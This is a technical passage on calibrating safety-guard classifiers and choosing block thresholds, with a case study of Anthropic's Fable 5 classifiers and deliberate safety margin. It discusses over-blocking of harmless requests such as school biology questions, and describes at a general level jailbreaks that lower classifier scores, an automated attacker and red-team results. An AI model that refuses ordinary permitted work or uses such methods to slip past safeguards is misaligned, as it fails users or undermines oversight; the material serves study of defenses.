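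The team trained a guard with 0.6 billion parameters this way, starting from the smallest Qwen3Guard, and tested it on kinds of agent logs and custom policies that were absent from the training data. The average ECE on three benchmarks was 7.9% with the penalty and 30.0% without it. Among corrections made after training, temperature scaling gave 18.5%, contextual calibration gave 15.3%, and Thermometer, an auxiliary model that learns to predict a suitable temperature for each task, gave 10.2%. The team fitted the scaling temperature on held-out examples from its own synthetic data, so this is another case where a temperature transferred poorly to unfamiliar texts.

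The lead over Thermometer is small, and the comparison is imperfect because the results probably come from different training runs. Temperature scaling cannot change F1 at a threshold of 0.5, yet on one benchmark F1 is 64.7 with temperature scaling and 66.8 for the guard trained without the penalty. On eight ordinary prompt and response benchmarks, the new guard's ECE was about 6.5%, almost the same as the original Qwen3Guard's.

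Pinneri and Louizos's method of training on paraphrases lowered ECE about as much as temperature scaling did, and combining the two gave the best calibration.

Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling made verdicts more consistent across paraphrases. Among responses that ShieldGemma had scored between 0.25 and 0.75, the share with at least one reversed verdict fell from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling cannot prevent a reversal at a threshold of 0.5, so the number of reversals must have stayed the same. The share probably fell because scaling softened the scores and moved many responses with stable verdicts into the middle range.

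## Choosing the threshold

Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the operator has to decide how probable harm must be before the system blocks a text. That decision depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### The cost rule

Let C_block be the cost of blocking a harmless text, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through, and p the probability that a text is harmful. Blocking the text is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × C_block on average. Allowing the text costs p × C_miss on average. Blocking is at least as cheap as allowing when:

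(1 − p) × C_block ≤ p × C_miss

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false block has a cost of 1 and a miss has a cost of 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The operator should then block a text that has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, although it is probably harmless, because the expected cost is 0.8 for blocking it and 1.8 for allowing it.

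The rule minimizes the average cost, but it may not give the lowest cost on a small sample. In the example of ten prompts, a threshold of 0.1 causes three false blocks and no misses, for a cost of 3. A threshold of 0.3 costs only 2, because it allows the harmless question about gas in the First World War, which scored 0.21. But if that score is calibrated, about one in five texts that score 0.21 is harmful, so blocking five of them costs about 4 and allowing them costs about 9.

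An operator can also skip the formula, try every possible threshold on a labeled sample and keep the one with the lowest total loss. This works with uncalibrated scores, but the sample needs the same share of harmful texts as the traffic, or weights that correct for the difference. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) compared the two approaches on a filter for which a false alarm counted more than a miss. The best thresholds on the validation set were consistently higher than the formula's. When a false alarm counted more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best threshold was 1, which made the filter useless. Scores that were too high for harmless edits would explain both results.

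### What overconfidence does to the rule

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases correctly. Suppose a guard is overconfident and a temperature of 5 would correct its scores. The operator wants to block every text with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, and so applies a threshold of 0.1 to the raw score. A raw score of 0.1 corresponds to a logit gap of −2.20, which becomes −0.44 after dividing by 5, or a calibrated probability of 0.39. The system therefore allows texts with a 30% chance of being harmful.

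The intended threshold is at a gap of −10.99, or a raw score of 0.000017. If a miss is r times as bad as a false block and the correct temperature is T, the raw threshold should be 1 / (1 + r^T). An operator who uses 1 / (1 + r) instead is treating a miss as only r^(1/T) times as bad. The table shows this for r = 9, including the lowest and highest temperatures that Hu fitted to general-purpose models.

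| Temperature | Calibrated probability at a raw score of 0.1 | Cost ratio this implies | Raw score that matches a probability of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction needed) | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| 2.7 (OLMo-2-7B) | 0.31 | 2.3 | 0.0026 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 0.000017 |
| 9.0 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.44 | 1.3 | 0.0000000026 |

Overconfidence does not affect a threshold of 0.5, but it moves the effective value of every other threshold toward 0.5. If a false block is nine times as bad as a miss, the operator would choose a threshold of 0.9. When the classifier needs a temperature of 5 to be calibrated, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a calibrated probability of only 0.61, so the classifier blocks too much.

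A difference in prevalence can move the threshold in the opposite direction. Suppose the temperature of 5 was fitted on a sample in which half the texts are harmful, but only 1% of the traffic is harmful. A probability of 0.1 in the traffic then corresponds to 0.92 in the sample, and to a raw score of 0.999994. The same cost ratio can therefore give a raw threshold very close to 0 or very close to 1.

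Recalibration that keeps the texts in the same order does not improve the available trade-offs. Any miss rate and false-block rate it can achieve together were already available at some raw threshold. Recalibration only changes which pair of rates the operator gets by entering "0.1". The exception is a system that rounds its scores to three decimals, because the operator then cannot use a raw threshold of 0.000017.

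### The default of 0.5

Many evaluations use a threshold of 0.5. Lek and colleagues chose it because operators often don't know the ratio of harmful to harmless texts, which they would need to find the best threshold. If the score is calibrated and a miss is as bad as a false block, 0.5 is the right threshold.

On the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an AUPRC of 90.9 but an F1 of only 26.2 at the default threshold. An AUPRC that high is possible only if some threshold gives an F1 of at least about 77, so the low F1 comes mostly from the threshold rather than from how the model ranks the responses.

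Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested guards on texts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 both reached their highest F1 at a threshold near 0.1. This fits the earlier evidence that both guards err toward "safe" on most benchmarks.

### The best F1

Another common rule is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 on a labeled sample. Ding and colleagues chose FlexGuard's thresholds this way. They recommend a default of 40 on its 100-point scale when the operator has neither labels nor a stated level of strictness.

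Maximizing F1 implicitly sets a cost ratio. F1 equals twice the number of harmful texts blocked, divided by the number of harmful texts plus the number of blocked texts. Blocking one more text that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. With calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1.

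A guard with a best F1 of 0.8 gets a threshold of 0.4, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false block. A guard with a best F1 of 0.2 gets a threshold of 0.1, which treats a miss as nine times as bad. This ratio depends on how good the guard is and how rare harmful texts are, though neither changes how bad a miss is.

The F-beta score lets the operator weight recall more or less heavily than precision. The best threshold is the highest achievable F-beta score divided by 1 + β², so a score of 0.8 with β = 2 gives a threshold of 0.16. *AlignTree* (2025), a paper on a jailbreak defense, used the F-beta score to choose thresholds for nine chatbots. For one of them, the chosen threshold was 0.59, close to the best value of 0.6 in a separate test.

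### Youden's index and the lowest harmful score

One rule is to choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is recall minus the false-block rate. The index weights both rates equally, however few texts are harmful. If the scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes it equals the prevalence of harmful texts. When 1% of the traffic is harmful, the operator therefore blocks every text with a probability of harm above 0.01, which treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false block.

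Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared this rule with a stricter one, which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. They trained three classifiers and chose thresholds on 100 harmful and 100 harmless statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups. The false-block rates below are calculated from their recall and accuracy.

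| Classifier | Rule | Threshold | Recall | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Youden's index | 0.48 | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | lowest harmful score | 0.13 | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | Youden's index | 0.37 | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | lowest harmful score | 0.15 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | both rules | 0.80 | 100% | 3% |

For BERT, the stricter rule catches 14 more of the 100 harmful statements and blocks 53 more of the 100 harmless ones. If 1% of traffic were harmful, the stricter rule would be worthwhile only if missing a harmful statement were more than about 375 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

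The lowest harmful score also depends on a single example, and it can fall but not rise as the sample grows. Kezins and colleagues had 10,000 harmful statements for another part of the study, and some scored between 0.002 and 0.070. All three classifiers would miss those statements at either threshold. The recall of 100% therefore applies only to the 100 statements used to set the threshold.

### A fixed false-block budget

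Operators often set a maximum false-block rate first and then choose the lowest threshold that stays within it. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, maximized F1 subject to a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The paper describes this limit as a deployment choice. It is roughly the rate above which users report starting to ignore or bypass the detector.

Different models need different thresholds to meet the same false-alarm budget. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) tested six models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. At a false-alarm budget of 2%, their thresholds ranged from 0.205 to 0.725, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another model's threshold. An operator who replaces one safety classifier with another faces the same problem, although the models in this test were not safety classifiers.

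A threshold may also exceed its false-alert budget on new traffic. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a filter that compares an email agent's replies with the messages it has read, to catch malicious instructions that the agent passes on. Xiao set the threshold to allow at most 3 false alerts on 192 legitimate replies, and it caused none. On 192 new replies with different request templates and source formats, the same threshold caused 15 false alerts (8%) for one language model and 69 (36%) for another. For the first model, it also caught only 1 of 19 replies that spread the instruction, while a threshold of 0.5 caught 11. The second model produced no such replies.

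Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even allowing for a threshold chosen on the same replies, the true rate on similar replies would rarely exceed about 4%. The filter measures text overlap and is much simpler than a guard model, but any classifier may be used on new kinds of harmless text. *Gate AI* checks for this by finding the threshold that would meet the same budget on each source of text and reporting how widely these thresholds vary.

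The operator also has to decide whether the false-block budget applies to each sentence or to each whole reply. Na's ResponseGuard checks a reply after every sentence and stops it as soon as a score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies but also 28.5% of harmless ones. If the checks were independent, a false-block rate of 3.3% per sentence would interrupt 28.5% of harmless ten-sentence replies. A budget for whole replies therefore needs a threshold based on each reply's highest score.

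### When harm is rare

Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones, and 0.1% of requests are harmful. Out of a million requests, the guard blocks 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only 8% of the blocked requests are harmful. If 10% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 91% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

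To compare the rules on this guard, we assume that its harmful and harmless scores form two bell curves of equal width (as in the calculation of d′) and that the operator has recalibrated the scores for this traffic. The last column gives the weighted total of errors, counting each false block as 1 and each miss as 9.

| Rule | Calibrated threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Implied cost ratio | Total cost |
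|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 0.5 | 456 | 100 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Best F1 | 0.31 | 547 | 240 | 2.3 | 4,300 |
| Cost rule, ratio of 9 | 0.1 | 691 | 940 | 9 | 3,700 |
| Budget of 1% false blocks | 0.0065 | 900 | 9,990 | 150 | 10,900 |
| Youden's index | 0.001 | 964 | 35,600 | 1,000 | 35,900 |
| Lowest score of 100 harmful examples (typical) | 0.00015 | 990 | 99,900 | 6,600 | 100,000 |

Turning the guard off would give a loss of 9,000, which is less than the last three rules give. Here, a 1% budget for false blocks is the right choice only if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false block. The worse someone considers a miss relative to a false block, the more false blocks they should allow.

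### Measuring a very low false-block rate

The table also shows that, at this prevalence, an operator who wants most blocked requests to be harmful needs a false-block rate below 0.1%. Checking such a rate takes many harmless examples, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of false blocks in the sample. With ten false blocks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly twice the estimate. With 100, the estimate is accurate to within about 20%.

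Getting 100 false blocks takes 10,000 harmless examples if the false-block rate is 1%, 100,000 if it is 0.1% and a million if it is 0.01%. If a sample contains no false blocks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of examples, so 3,000 harmless texts without an error show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Hu's comparison of guards used about 600 harmless texts, so a false-block rate of 1% would be estimated from about six errors.

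The operator does not need to label every example to estimate the false-block rate. At the cost-rule threshold in the table, the guard would block about 160 of 100,000 random requests, about 94 of them harmless. Reviewing the 160 blocked requests gives the number of false blocks, and nearly all the other requests can be counted as harmless without review. This review does not measure the miss rate, because the missed requests are among those nobody reviewed.

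### Hu's map of the cheapest moderator

Hu used costs to choose between models instead of thresholds. With π for the prevalence and λ for the cost of a miss relative to a false block, the average cost per text is:

R = (1 − π) × false-block rate + π × λ × miss rate

He calculated this for six general-purpose models at 15 combinations of π and λ and mapped the model with the lowest value at each combination. His map leaves out the dedicated guards and the option of using no moderator. The rows marked "guards" are calculated from his error rates for the four guards he tested, and they include blocking nothing and blocking everything as options.

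| Cost of a miss | Options | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hu's map | OLMo | OLMo | OLMo | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B |
| 1 | guards | block nothing | block nothing | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
| 5 | Hu's map | OLMo | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B |
| 5 | guards | block nothing | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | WildGuard | WildGuard |
| 10 | Hu's map | OLMo | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Gemma |
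| 10 | guards | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | WildGuard | WildGuard | block everything |

Hu concludes that OLMo, which rarely flags anything, is the best choice when at most 5% of texts are harmful. His map supports this only if a miss is weighted the same as a false block, in which case OLMo is best up to 10%. At the map's higher weights for a miss, OLMo is best only at 1%.

Blocking nothing has a lower cost than OLMo in all five cells where OLMo beats the other moderators. For example, when 1% of texts are harmful and a miss costs 10, OLMo costs 0.151 per text and blocking nothing costs 0.100. Gemma beats the other moderators only where half the texts are harmful and a miss costs 10, but it costs 0.511 per text there and blocking everything costs 0.500. Using a moderator has a lower cost than blocking everything or blocking nothing only in the nine cells where Qwen is the best moderator.

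The guards' rows are less exact because their error rates come from six of Hu's seven benchmarks, but they still show the pattern the cost rule predicts. Llama Guard 3, which has few false blocks, has the lowest cost when harm is rare or misses matter little, and WildGuard, which misses less, has the lowest cost when harm is common or misses matter a lot.

This does not mean that an operator with 1% harmful traffic should turn its moderator off. Hu's harmless texts include many that look dangerous, so false-block rates on ordinary traffic are probably much lower. He also evaluated every model at a single threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, a moderator does no worse than blocking nothing, because the operator can always raise the threshold until the moderator blocks nothing.

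A model's error rates also depend on the classification prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false-block rate on the WildGuard prompts rose from 5% to 31%, and its miss rate fell from 33% to 9%. An operator who rewrites the classification prompt should therefore choose the threshold again.

### Whether anyone can state the costs

Many operators would object that they can't put a number on the harm each kind of error does. The harms of blocking a homework question and leaking a nerve agent recipe have no common unit, and nobody knows how often a leaked recipe leads to an attack.

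Choosing a threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a wrongful block, even if no one states it. On a calibrated score, a threshold of t is optimal when this ratio is (1 − t) / t, which is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 9 at 0.1 and 99 at 0.01. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) chooses a threshold without any stated costs, then uses this relation to calculate the "equivalent" cost for which the threshold would be optimal.

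A threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a false block and the harm of a miss, but that doesn't mean anyone agrees with the ratio. If the scores are uncalibrated, the operator cannot even calculate it. Choosing a threshold from such a ratio also assumes that every false block does the same harm, but the thousandth false alarm of the day may do more damage than the first because users or reviewers have stopped paying attention. A false-alarm budget represents that kind of limit better than a fixed harm per error does.

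A single cost ratio is also too crude for texts that differ in severity. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that the rule can give each case its own threshold when misclassification costs differ. An operator could then use a low threshold for text about weapons and a higher one for rude jokes.

Still, a rough range is often enough. If an operator can say only that a miss is between 20 and 200 times as bad as a false block, the calibrated threshold for the invented guard with 0.1% harmful traffic lies between 0.005 and 0.048. At 0.005, the guard catches 91% of harmful requests, with about 12,200 false blocks per million requests. At 0.048, it catches 76%, with about 1,900. The range rules out Youden's index, as well as the default of 0.5 and the best F1, which would catch barely half of the harmful requests. The 1% budget falls within the range, so an operator who prefers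 to set a budget could keep it.

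## Blocking probably harmless requests as a safety margin

An operator who considers a miss hundreds of times as bad as a false block should set the threshold on a calibrated classifier below 0.01, and will knowingly block requests that are probably harmless. Some developers block even more because they don't trust the scores near the threshold, or because they expect attackers to push the scores down. The requests that a developer judges probably harmless but blocks on purpose form a safety margin. The main public example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026.

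### Fable 5's classifiers and fallback

Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which is for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners that defend software infrastructure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists four areas that Fable 5's new classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

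The classifiers check both what Fable 5 receives and what it writes. In cybersecurity, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model. The system then uses the results from both to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks cover everything Fable 5 reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything risky.

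In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model then answers instead, and the app tells the user. At launch this fallback was Opus 4.8, which still handles cybersecurity, but Opus 5 now handles biology. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal.

The fallback reduces both losses in the cost rule. A harmless user who is blocked loses only the difference in quality between the two models. For a miss, only the extra harm that Fable 5 makes possible counts, because Opus might have given an attacker some help anyway. Suppose that extra harm is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless user outright, which gives a threshold of 0.01. If the fallback cuts the harm of a false block to a tenth, the threshold drops to about 0.001. The case for a wide margin is therefore strongest where the better model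 adds a lot of danger and little everyday usefulness.

### What the margin contains

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
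| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | block a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging, patching, analyzing logs | allow, with some false blocks |

The margin consists mostly of the third category and includes part of the fourth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass, and that the margin is much larger than in any earlier launch. A larger margin catches more of the harmful requests that look nearly harmless. It also limits what minor jailbreaks can achieve, since an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

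The margin had its first public test within days. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality. Anthropic later found in its own tests that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It therefore classes the bypass as a minor jailbreak that bypassed only the safety margin.

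Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode shows that a safety margin can absorb minor jailbreaks only if the developer is free to tolerate them. If outsiders treat each one as a failure and the developer fixes it, the developer needs a second margin to protect the first.

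### How much traffic it affected

Some press accounts of the launch reported that the safeguards affected 0.05% of queries, while others reported under 5% of sessions. Anthropic wrote in its launch text that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions" and that over 95% of sessions involve no fallback. The 0.05% figure probably comes from an older system, because Anthropic had reported that refusal rate for the classifiers it described in January 2026.

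The share of sessions with a fallback is easy to confuse with the share of requests. If a session contained 20 requests and each had the same independent chance of a fallback, a 5% session rate would correspond to a request rate of about 0.26%. Real fallbacks cluster in certain subjects and conversations, so the conversion is uncertain.

The 5% also includes correct blocks. Since most sessions are harmless, it is still a rough upper limit on the share of harmless sessions that the safeguards interrupted. But it is an average over all users, and a biologist might trigger the fallback in nearly every session while a novelist never does.

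### Complaints from users and evaluators

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, encountered the fallback in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Other users encountered it on their first message. Because the checks also read files and memory, a greeting could trigger a block if the user's project concerned disease. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, told his followers that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

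*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable 5 through Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 each |

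One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the block rates are rough, but because all 15 biology questions were blocked, the true rate for this kind of biology question is unlikely to be below about 80%.

Security researchers seem to have had a different experience. The classifiers let through every exam question about computer security and mainly affect practical work. According to Anthropic's help page, users should expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even though Fable 5 can assist with routine tasks. ALICE, a company that tested the safeguards for Anthropic before launch, found that they blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently.

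*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects reports from independent evaluators who had trouble measuring Fable 5. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and the team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured an accuracy of 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus's correct answers account for the difference, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the set.

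These evaluators chose questions for their difficulty, not to represent ordinary traffic, so their figures of 8% and 38% do not contradict Anthropic's 5%. The Batch raises the more lasting problem that a score measured with the classifiers on can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The exam test describes the blocked giraffe question as a misfire, but the policy at the time required blocking it even though it was harmless. Recalibrating against that policy, by temperature scaling or any other method, would have left the block in place.

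Anthropic uses the term "false positive" in two ways. In describing the margin, it applies the term to any block of a benign prompt. For Fable 5.1, the September successor, it counts only "uses the classifier is not intended to block", so deliberately blocking a harmless request is not an error.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifier may have improved, or more of the harmless requests it blocks may now count as intended rather than as false positives. Anthropic also says the new safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

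### The August biology revision

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A developer can achieve such a reduction in three ways, and they have different effects on missed harms:

- Raising the threshold also lets more harmful requests through.
- Retraining the classifier can improve the ranking, and then misses need not rise.
- Redrawing the policy changes which requests the classifier is supposed to block. A request that used to count as a correct block becomes a false one, and another may stop counting as a miss.

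When developers reduce the share of harmless requests a classifier blocks, the effect on safety depends on whether they raise the threshold or retrain the classifier. Suppose a classifier has a d′ (the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations) of 3 and blocks 60% of harmless biology requests. It then misses about 0.06% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold until it blocks 9% of harmless requests, a cut of 85%, increases the miss rate to 4.9%. Retraining could make the same cut without increasing the miss rate, but it would have to raise d′ from 3 to 4.6.

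Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded from allowed content, and described harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier on new data created from the revised rules. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving toward the harmful end, but the announcement gives no numerical threshold. Everyday health questions, school biology and much clinical work now pass, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

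Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no miss rate before or after the change, no number of test cases and no results from attacks on the new version. It also doesn't say how often biology fallbacks occurred before the 85% reduction. If they had occurred in 2% of sessions, for example, they would now occur in 0.3%. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction comes from ranking requests better and how much from allowing more of them.

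Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any output, and says that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, presumably because more of them are mistakes.

### Published operating points

Anthropic had published clearer refusal figures for earlier systems. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules. They cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests and raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic for a two-stage system. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*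 describes the newer system as more reliable and much cheaper to run but gives no figures.

| System | Effect on ordinary use | Evidence on missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers (2025) | 0.38 points more refusals on live traffic | 4.4% of automated jailbreaks succeeded |
| Constitutional classifiers (2026) | 0.05% of live traffic refused | no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attacks |
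| Fable 5 (June 2026) | fallback in under 5% of sessions | automated attacker completed 5% of short cyber tasks |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11% of harmless English responses blocked | 31% of harmful ones missed |

The 0.05% figure is a share of requests and the 5% figure is a share of sessions, so with the 20-request session assumed earlier, the increase is closer to fivefold than a hundredfold. The older classifiers also targeted a narrow set of weapons questions, while Fable 5's classifiers cover most of biology and much of cybersecurity. Only Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 are strictly an operating point, because both rates were measured on labeled texts from one test set.

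The system card's closest equivalent to a recall figure comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in a browser engine. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. Given three misses, the true miss rate on similar attempts could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2%. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, so the test measures how often the system eventually notices a long attack, rather than how often it catches each harmful request. The attempts were also undisguised.

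To test disguised attacks, Anthropic built an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation after every block and had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5% of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. In a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards, participants found two jailbreaks for single tasks and none that worked in general. The wide margin slows skilled attackers but does not stop them. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single offensive questions within a few hours, and several steps of a longer attack after about two more days.

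The same document reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless but sensitive prompts through the API and 0.49% on Anthropic's website. These rates are hard to reconcile with the complaints unless a prompt answered by Opus was not counted as a refusal. They probably measure how often the models themselves refused, which gives little information about the safety margin.

### When a margin is justified

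The most obvious justification for the margin is the severity of the harm that a missed request could cause. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the version without these safeguards, falls short of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If one in 10,000 requests in the margin comes from such an attacker, blocking them all is worthwhile when the extra harm from a miss is more than 10,000 times the loss to a harmless user. The harm from helping someone build a pandemic weapon could easily be that large.

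No answer to the giraffe question helps anyone build a weapon, and Opus answers it anyway. The only good reason to block it is that the classifier could not yet tell such questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The better classifier arrived 59 days after launch, and Fable 5 was available for about 40 of those days. For people who never ask about biology, having the model with an imprecise classifier was clearly better than not having it. That benefit justifies a margin only while the developer is working to narrow it, and a company that earns money from an early release is not a neutral judge of whether early access is worth the blocked questions.

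Severity also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and considers it beneficial to allow the rest. As those models improve, a fixed safety margin provides less protection.

A second justification for the margin is that scores near the threshold are unreliable, because jailbreaks can lower them. Suppose an attacker rewords a harmful request and its score falls from 0.90 to 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 would let the request through, but a threshold of 0.1 would still block it. A margin doesn't help when the classifier scores a harmful request near zero, because the request gets through at either threshold. To choose the width of a margin, a developer would have to measure how far real attacks move the scores. Anthropic has published how often attacks succeed, but its published accounts of the margin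 don't include this measurement.

Verified access matters because the same request can be dangerous from one person and routine from another. Suppose one in 50 members of the public who ask for a working exploit is an attacker, compared with one in 5,000 vetted security professionals who ask. At a threshold of 0.01, the system should block the request from the public (probability 0.02) and allow it from the professionals (0.0002). A classifier can't make this distinction from the text alone, because the text is identical.

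Verified access also makes the margin less harmful, because the people it hinders most can get access another way. At launch, security partners could use Mythos 5, but biologists had only the promise of a program "in the coming weeks", so the margin was hardest to justify in biology, where it was widest. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to some of its models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify, and anyone who stole a verified account would get the same access as its owner.

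## Thresholds for separate harm categories

Anthropic set a wider margin for biology than for other subjects. An operator who wants to set different margins for different harms needs a score for each harm category, and not every guard model provides these scores.

### Where category scores come from

Moderation services usually return one score per category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of OpenAI's service, which used a small language model with eight separate output layers, one for each category. The paper found that the categories interfered with each other less than they did with a single shared layer. The current version returns a score and a yes/no flag for each of 13 categories, plus an overall flag.

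ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, so screening a text for six harms takes six runs. *ShieldGemma* gives this formula for each score:

score = (exp(LL(Yes) / T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes) / T) + exp(LL(No) / T) + 2α)

LL is the log probability the model gives the word. T works like the temperature in temperature scaling. The constant α pulls the score toward 0.5, most strongly when the model gives little probability to either word. The same T and α apply to all the harms. The published results use T = 1 and α = 0, which leaves the scores uncorrected.

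Llama Guard outputs category codes only after it has output "unsafe", so the probability of a category code depends on that verdict. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and, given that verdict, gives the code for criminal planning a probability of 0.8, the joint probability is 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24. An operator who used 0.8 as the category score would overstate the risk more than threefold.

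In ordinary use, the guard would output "safe" for this text and stop without assigning a category. To obtain the 0.24, a program has to insert the word "unsafe" and read the probabilities that follow. Those probabilities apply only to the first code on the list, because each later code depends on the ones before it.

Inan and colleagues get a separate score for each category by putting only that category in the prompt and reading the score from the first word of the model's output. To train the model for this use, they removed the violated categories from the prompt in some training examples and changed the label to "safe". So if the prompt lists only self-harm, "safe" means that the text does not break the self-harm rule, even if it explains how to build a bomb.

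### Combining the scores

Llama Guard's overall score is the probability of "unsafe". When a classifier scores each category separately, the overall score is usually the highest category score. *OpenAI Moderation*, the documentation of a Mozilla.ai tool that calls OpenAI's service, describes a default rule that blocks a text if its highest category score is above 0.5 or if OpenAI flags it.

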